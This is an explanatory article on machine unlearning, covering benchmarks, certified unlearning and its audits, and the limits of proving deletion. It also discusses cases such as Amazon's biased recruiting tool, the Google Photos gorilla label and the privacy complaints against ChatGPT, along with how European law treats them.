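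The researchers tested 12 methods on four models. On TOFU, most runs barely changed these values. The unlearning may have failed, or there may have been little to undo because learning about the invented authors had changed the trained model only slightly. The changes were clearer on MUSE-Books, a benchmark that asks models to forget the Harry Potter books. With NPO on Llama 3.1 8B, the values shifted by 13.29 per cent for the forget set and 0.03 per cent for the related text. But results for one model often didn't hold for another. On the multiple-choice benchmark, RMU did almost nothing to the largest model, mostly affected the target in two others, and affected related text at least as much as the target in the fourth.

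Ataee and Triantafillou caution that a large shift doesn't show whether the model lost the knowledge, suppressed it or came to express it differently. They also distinguish undoing the influence of particular training data from removing a concept wherever it came from. TOFU mainly tests whether a method can undo the influence of particular data, so a good score is weak evidence that the method could remove a stereotype.

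### Certified unlearning and how to audit it

Certified unlearning offers a mathematical guarantee in place of a test score. Unlike exact unlearning, such as retraining in shards, it allows a limited difference from training without the forget set, described by two numbers, ε and δ. As before, U(A(D), F) is the model after unlearning and A(R) is one trained only on the retain set. A method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set F and every set S of possible models,

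Pr[U(A(D), F) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(R) in S] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. In words, no outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely after unlearning as after training without the data, or the reverse, apart from a small allowance δ. (The comparison can also be with some other procedure that uses only the retain set.) If both numbers are 0, unlearning is exact. An ε of 0.1 allows a factor of about 1.1, which is a strong guarantee, while an ε of 10 allows a factor of 22,000.

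The proofs rest on assumptions that a real network may not meet. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, therefore test the claims by experiment:

1. Pick some training examples at random from a pool, train a model on them together with the retain set, and make it unlearn them. It never sees the rest of the pool.
2. Using only the unlearned model, guess which examples it unlearned and which it never saw.
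3. Repeat this many times, and work out the smallest ε that could explain so many correct guesses.

The calculation is simplest with a pool of two pictures, of which the model learns and unlearns one. Call the two possible results model 1 and model 2. If δ is 0, each is within a factor e^ε of the same reference, which saw neither picture, so they are within a factor e^(2ε) of each other. If the auditor guesses correctly with probability p, then p/(1 − p) can be at most e^(2ε), and so

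ε ≥ ½ × ln(p / (1 − p))

An auditor who is right half the time learns nothing, because the lower bound on ε is 0. An auditor who is right 90 per cent of the time has shown that ε is at least 1.1, and can reject a claim that it is 0.5. A real audit also has to allow for lucky guesses. Larger pools can give much higher bounds. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 pictures out of 20, so an auditor who named exactly the right 10 half the time would show that ε is at least 6.

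On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the audit gave a bound of 142.5 for a method that uses the same curvature formula as influence functions. The method's proof assumes a convex loss, which a deep network doesn't have. A guarantee with an ε of 142.5 would be worthless, since e^142.5 is a 62-digit number. Two methods with no guarantee, gradient ascent and continuing to train on the retain set, had bounds of about 80. But on text from Shakespeare's plays, the bound for gradient ascent was only 0.17, so results from one dataset may not apply to another.

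For one certified method whose proof does cover deep networks, the bound stayed close to 0 even when the researchers loosened the method's guarantee to an ε of 100,000. This is consistent with the guarantee, but either the method removes far more than it guarantees or the audit is too weak to detect what remains. A low bound therefore doesn't prove removal, although a high one can disprove it. The main calculation also covers only a δ of 0, while certified methods usually allow a slightly larger δ.

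### Why the final weights cannot prove deletion

The guarantee and the audit both concern a procedure that someone can run many times, but a person who asks a company to delete their data wants to know whether it was removed from one particular model. In 2022 Anvith Thudi and colleagues argued that inspecting the model's final weights cannot settle this, because the same weights could have come from training with or without the person's record.

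Their argument relies on how networks learn from small batches of records. Each step changes the weights according to the average slope of the loss over the batch, so two different batches with the same average slope have the same effect. For example, if a model has a single weight that each step moves towards the average of a batch of numbers, a batch of 1 and 9 has the same effect as a batch of 4 and 6, because both average 5. A company that trained on the 9 could write a false training record that lists 4 and 6 for that step, and the record would lead to exactly the weights the model has. The company could then claim that it had never used the 9, or that it had deleted it, without changing the model.

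In a real network the forged batches match only approximately, but an auditor has to accept some error because honest retraining doesn't reproduce the same weights either. Thudi and colleagues concluded that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, so an auditor has to check what the company did.

The argument is weaker for a long random secret, because a model trained on ordinary records is unlikely to reproduce one. It is much stronger for a stereotype, because many different collections of sentences could give a model the same link between "nurse" and "she". The link is therefore almost no evidence of which sentences the model learned from.

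### Evidence that costs privacy

*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, November 2026) proposed that companies should build evidence of deletion into the unlearned model. The evidence is a gap between the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to the words of an answer. For each word, the company subtracts the natural logarithm of the unlearned model's probability from that of the original model's, then averages the differences. If the original gave every word of a deleted answer a probability of 50 per cent and the unlearned model gives each one 0.1 per cent, the gap is 6.2. For data that the company kept, the gap should be near 0.

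Some unlearning methods leave no clear gap, so Tiwary and colleagues train the model further until the gap is at least 6 on the deleted data and near 0 on the rest. The company can then show which data it treated as deleted. But outsiders may also notice the model's odd behaviour and learn that someone asked for the deletion. In their tests, the extra training raised an attacker's advantage, on a scale from 0 (pure guessing) to 0.5 (always right), from 0.11 to 0.26 for one method and from 0.10 to 0.30 for gradient ascent.

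A second stage hides the gap again. The original model drafts each answer, and the system rejects any draft with a large gap and tries again without the rejected words. Across the 11 methods tested, this brought the attacker's advantage to between 0.11 and 0.15. However, the model answering the public is still the one that learned the deleted data, with a filter in front of it, so the data is suppressed rather than removed. A user who objects to the company keeping their data at all would have good reason to be dissatisfied. The filter can also block too much. On a benchmark of news articles, where the deleted and kept texts overlap heavily, the average score for kept knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

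The gap is limited evidence because the first stage trains the model to produce the number the audit measures. It shows that the company made a second model that treats the data differently, but not that the data's influence is gone. Tiwary and colleagues also warn that if the weights leaked, an attacker might use the gap to work out exactly what the user wanted deleted. They therefore advise against using the method on models with public weights without other safeguards.

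### Why a stereotype is harder to check

In TOFU, the retained data support the forgotten facts because the invented authors resemble one another. A model trained on 180 of them can partly guess the answers about the other 20. Every unlearned model failed Yang and Yeung's check on TOFU because its loss was far lower on the forgotten answers than on answers about things it had never learned. But the reference model, retrained without the 20 forgotten authors, also had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 on them, compared with about 8 on unrelated questions. Even a model that had properly forgotten those authors would therefore not have reached 8.

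Yang and Yeung prove a more general version of this. Suppose a tester has no model retrained without the forgotten data to compare against, and has to use facts the model never learned to judge how unfamiliar a forgotten fact should be. If a model might be able to work out the forgotten fact from the retained data, the tester can't tell how far the forgetting should have gone, and no rule for choosing among unlearned models works in every case. This is usually the case with stereotypes, since a model can still link "nurse" with "she" through nurses called Mary.

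The other controls are also hard to reproduce for a real stereotype. Someone testing a planted fact can invent 16 more that no model has learned, but a language model has already learned something about any set of real occupations. The tester also can't list the training sentences that support the stereotype, and Xu and colleagues argue that a request to remove such an association needs an explicit target and an explicit reference for judging the result.

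The reference used to judge an unlearned model could give "he" and "she" equal odds after "nurse", or it could match the proportions of men and women in nursing. In a country where one nurse in eight is a man, a model that gave "he" a probability of about 12 per cent would match the second reference but be far from the first. More accurate measurement would not settle which reference is right, because the choice depends on what counts as unprejudiced.

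Researchers could get an undisputed reference by planting a stereotype. They might invent an occupation, write 1,000 sentences about it with "she" in 900 of them, and train one model on those sentences and a second on the same sentences with "she" and "he" evenly split. They could then test whether an unlearning method makes the first model resemble the second. This would be a better test for this purpose than TOFU, because the target would be a pattern across many sentences. But the invented occupation would lack the connections that a real one has. The word "nurse" is connected with caregivers, receptionists, uniforms and a great deal of true information about hospitals, so a method that worked on the invented occupation could still fail on nursing.

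## Hiring software, photo labels and false statements about people

Companies that find a harmful association in software already in use rarely know exactly what to remove from it, and rarely have a retrained version to compare it with. People outside the company have even less information, because they can usually see only the software's output.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014 Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh to build software that would rate job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) gave the first public account of the project, based on interviews with five anonymous sources who knew it. The team built 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs. Amazon had received these CVs over ten years, mostly from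 men.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring models for software developers and other technical jobs treated women and men differently. They gave lower scores to CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to those of graduates from two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the models to treat the terms about women as neutral, but Dastin's sources said this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't sort people in other discriminatory ways. Suppose, for example, that a model subtracts 2 points for "women's" and adds 1 point for "executed", which appears on 40 per cent of men's CVs and 20 per cent of women's. If engineers set the penalty for "women's" to zero, men still score 0.2 points more on average because of "executed". With a hundred such words, the average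 gap would be 20 points. Retraining the model without "women's" could widen the gap, because the other words might take over some of its weight, much as the age term in the kidney formula changed when race was left out.

Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models often recommended unqualified people and gave almost random results. The case is therefore weak evidence that nobody could have removed the bias. Amazon might have put more work into the tool if it had been good at finding programmers.

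Dropping the project ended the association's influence only where Amazon stopped using the models. One of Dastin's sources said the company kept a much weaker version for chores such as deleting duplicate profiles. Another said a new team would try again with a focus on diversity. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

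Outsiders could check very little of this. With access to the tool, they could have submitted pairs of CVs that differed in a single word, but that would have tested only the words they thought of. A lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union told Dastin that applicants may never know that an employer has used such software on them.

### The gorilla label in Google Photos

In June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, then a new app, had labelled pictures of him and a friend as "gorillas". Both of them are Black. Google apologised and stopped the app from using that label.

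The cause seems to have been a lack of data. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) cites two former employees who said that Google had trained the system on too few photos of Black people and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release. Unlearning cannot make up for missing data, so Google needed more photos of Black people. The company says it has since diversified its image collections, but while the label is blocked, users cannot tell whether the new photos solved the problem.

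Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (January 2018) described a test of the app with 40,000 images. The app found pandas, poodles, baboons and orangutans, but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking all four words.

The latest published test of the label appears to be from May 2023, when The New York Times tried 44 images. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. This time it also found no baboons or orangutans, so Google had probably widened the block since 2018. Apple's photo app failed in the same way. A Google spokesman said that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes did not outweigh the risk of harm. Google has since added a search that uses its Gemini models, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI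 search* (2026), so the result may no longer describe the app.

The block suppressed the label, and a test of another Google product suggests that the ability to recognise gorillas remained. When the reporters showed a picture of a gorilla to Google Lens, which searches the web with photos, it returned pictures of other gorillas without naming the animal. That doesn't show that Google's software still confused Black people with gorillas. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist, speculated that Google and Apple might by then have been able to tell people from other primates but did not want to risk another mistake.

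The risk is hard to rule out because the app handles so many photos. Google Photos had 500 million users in 2018. If each had 1,000 pictures of people, an error rate of one in a billion would still produce 500 offensive labels. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below one in a billion would take about three billion test pictures without a mistake. Blocking the word prevents the error at once and does little harm, because few people need to search for gorillas. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label for this reason, "at least for a while".

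Blocking certain words doesn't prevent similar mistakes that use other words. Years later, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, according to a former employee, and Google rushed to fix the problem before release. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), a writer complains that Apple's app confused a late grandmother, who was Black, with a dog. Apple's system is separate from Google's, but in 2023 its search also failed to find most primates.

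Anyone with a picture of a gorilla can check in a minute whether the block still works. But the block prevents the more important test of whether the system would make the original mistake without it.

### A wrong birthday and an invented crime

Google could block "gorilla" without making its photo app much less useful, but blocking a person's name limits a chatbot more. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person.

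According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it had no way to do so. OpenAI said it could filter answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. It also did not disclose what data it held about him or where the data came from. Noyb asked the authority to investigate, to make OpenAI answer his data access request and handle personal data lawfully, and to fine the company.

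The second complaint, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, concerns a more serious falsehood. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. No one had ever accused him of a crime, but the answer correctly said that he had three sons and that his hometown was Trondheim. When he complained, OpenAI sent him a template reply, according to noyb's *Complaint* (2025). noyb asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about him. It also asks for a temporary limit on the use of his data and suggests a fine.

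ChatGPT had stopped telling the story by then, because OpenAI had added a web search for questions about people. The search is a form of outweighing, like giving a model a current document with each question. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) objects that the false information may still be in the model, and that ChatGPT uses people's conversations for training by default. It concludes that Holmen cannot be sure the story is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model.

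Even retraining might not be enough. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 analysis by Jansen and Per Meyerdierks, points out that a hallucination is new content, not a copy of something false in the training data. If no document called Holmen a murderer, there is no forget set to leave out, and a model retrained from scratch could invent the same story or another one. In the hypothetical case of Dorian, a company could remove the false accusations and retrain, but Holmen needs a model that answers "I don't know" when it has no information about a person.

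Leaving Holmen's personal details out of training might help a little, if the model had learned them at all. It could have got the number of sons and the town right by chance, and Holmen can't find out without access to the training data. The risk from the old conversation is easier to deal with, because OpenAI can keep that text out of future training.

The fine-tuning that noyb requests could make the model more accurate about Holmen, but it would not provide the certainty that noyb says only retraining can give. Holmen could check the result by asking the model about himself in many different ways, but he could not use a probe or a relearning test because both require access to the model itself.

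OpenAI now offers more than it offered Schrems. *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how people can ask OpenAI to keep certain information about them out of ChatGPT's responses. The company's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, also lets people request the correction or removal of inaccurate output. Both offers concern ChatGPT's output, and OpenAI does not promise in either to change what the model has learned.

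Neither complaint had led to a decision by late 2026. In the birthday case, the Austrian authority tried to settle the complaint, then decided that it was not solely responsible. The Irish Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. It was still pending about 29 months after filing, according to noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*. The Irish commission also took over as lead authority in Holmen's case, which noyb listed as pending 20 months after filing.

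### Retraining or destroying the model

Companies sometimes retrain a model to remove unwanted material, as Stability AI did with explicit pictures in the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0. Aslam and colleagues report that this made such images harder to produce but also made the model worse in some other respects. Artists had also asked the company to leave out their work, because version 1.5 could closely imitate their styles. The company's founder confirmed that version 2.0 had still learned from their pictures. Stability AI later let artists opt out of the training data for version 3.0.

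Aslam and colleagues conclude from this that people may sometimes have a moral right to demand that a developer retrain a model, because retraining is possible. It would be unreasonable to demand that a friend completely forget an embarrassing evening, since the friend can't do so. The argument is strong for a large group such as artists, whose work a company could leave out of the training data for its next version. It is weaker for a single person who wants a large model retrained immediately, and it doesn't help someone in Holmen's position if the training data never contained the falsehood.

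Retraining also leaves existing copies of the old model untouched. Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion still circulate through unofficial channels, so people who want explicit images or an artist's style can keep using them. Because the weights of both versions are public, outsiders can compare what they produce, probe their internal values and train them further, which they can't do with ChatGPT's weights. But testing the weights can't prove that the filter caught every explicit picture. Outsiders would need to examine the training data to check that.

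A regulator can go further and order a company to destroy a model. In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about its face recognition feature and had broken its promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under the settlement, the company had to delete those photos and any face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

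Destroying a model removes all of its associations, including useful ones, so nobody has to find the harmful ones or agree on a forget set. It also leaves no model to test, so outsiders cannot verify the deletion by experiment. The FTC required Everalbum to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, which gives the company a legal reason to tell the truth but doesn't show whether a copy survives.

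The Everalbum order was a response to how the company had obtained and kept its data, not to prejudice in its models. If a company destroyed a biased hiring model and trained a new one on the same CVs, the new model would probably learn the same bias, so the company would still have to change the data or the training.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. Article 5 requires companies to keep personal data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. People can also access the data a company holds about them (Article 15), have errors corrected (Article 16) and, in certain circumstances, have the data erased (Article 17). These rules don't cover a general stereotype, because it is not information about a particular person.

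In 2014 Mario Costeja González won the best-known European case on the right to be forgotten, against Google Spain, over search results that led to outdated information about his past financial difficulties. Google had to delist the links, which suppresses a page in certain search results but does not delete it.

Noyb argues that hiding false information is not enough when the company still holds it, because the GDPR applies to internal data as much as to published data. This objection is sound if a model's weights contain personal data, but it is difficult to say when they do. Jansen asks whether every false statement that a chatbot makes about a real person counts as personal data in the first place. He argues that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen, with its dates, ages and prison sentence, reads as factual.

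The EU's AI Act focuses more on what a system does. Providers of high-risk systems, which include recruiting software, must identify risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. They must eliminate or reduce those risks as far as technically feasible, and any remaining risk must be acceptable. The Act also requires companies to reduce systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models. An early draft of the EU's code of practice included large-scale discrimination among those risks.

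These duties do not depend on removing an association. Marino and colleagues argue that success should be judged by ordinary measures of bias, such as differences in accuracy between groups. By that standard, Amazon could have met its duty with a tool that still held the old association, as long as the remaining risk of discrimination was acceptable. Neutralising the word "women's" would not have been enough if proxies still disadvantaged women.

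The Act's separate rules about training data may be stricter. Marino and colleagues think providers must meet them in the dataset itself, so no later change to the model can make up for a breach. But they say it is unclear whether a company that repairs its data must also remove the old data's influence from models it has already trained. If it must, unlearning could be a cheaper alternative to retraining.

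No authority appears to have accepted approximate unlearning as enough to comply with either law. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said that an authority could order a company to erase an unlawfully developed model. France's authority, CNIL, was more flexible in February 2025. It said that cost or practical difficulty could sometimes justify refusing a request to change a model, and that it would otherwise consider what solutions were reasonably available to the developer. That leaves room for approximate methods but doesn't approve any. In 2025, Marino and colleagues asked lawmakers to endorse unlearning explicitly as a way to comply with AI regulation, and to settle the open questions.

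The courts have not settled the matter either. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in November 2024. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes this as the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, and PPC Land reports that the ruling was based almost entirely on a point of procedure.

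The law may also change before the Irish commission decides the two ChatGPT complaints. noyb's *AI* describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which holds the EU Council's presidency. According to noyb, which is campaigning against the proposal, it would put AI companies' profits ahead of people's fundamental rights.
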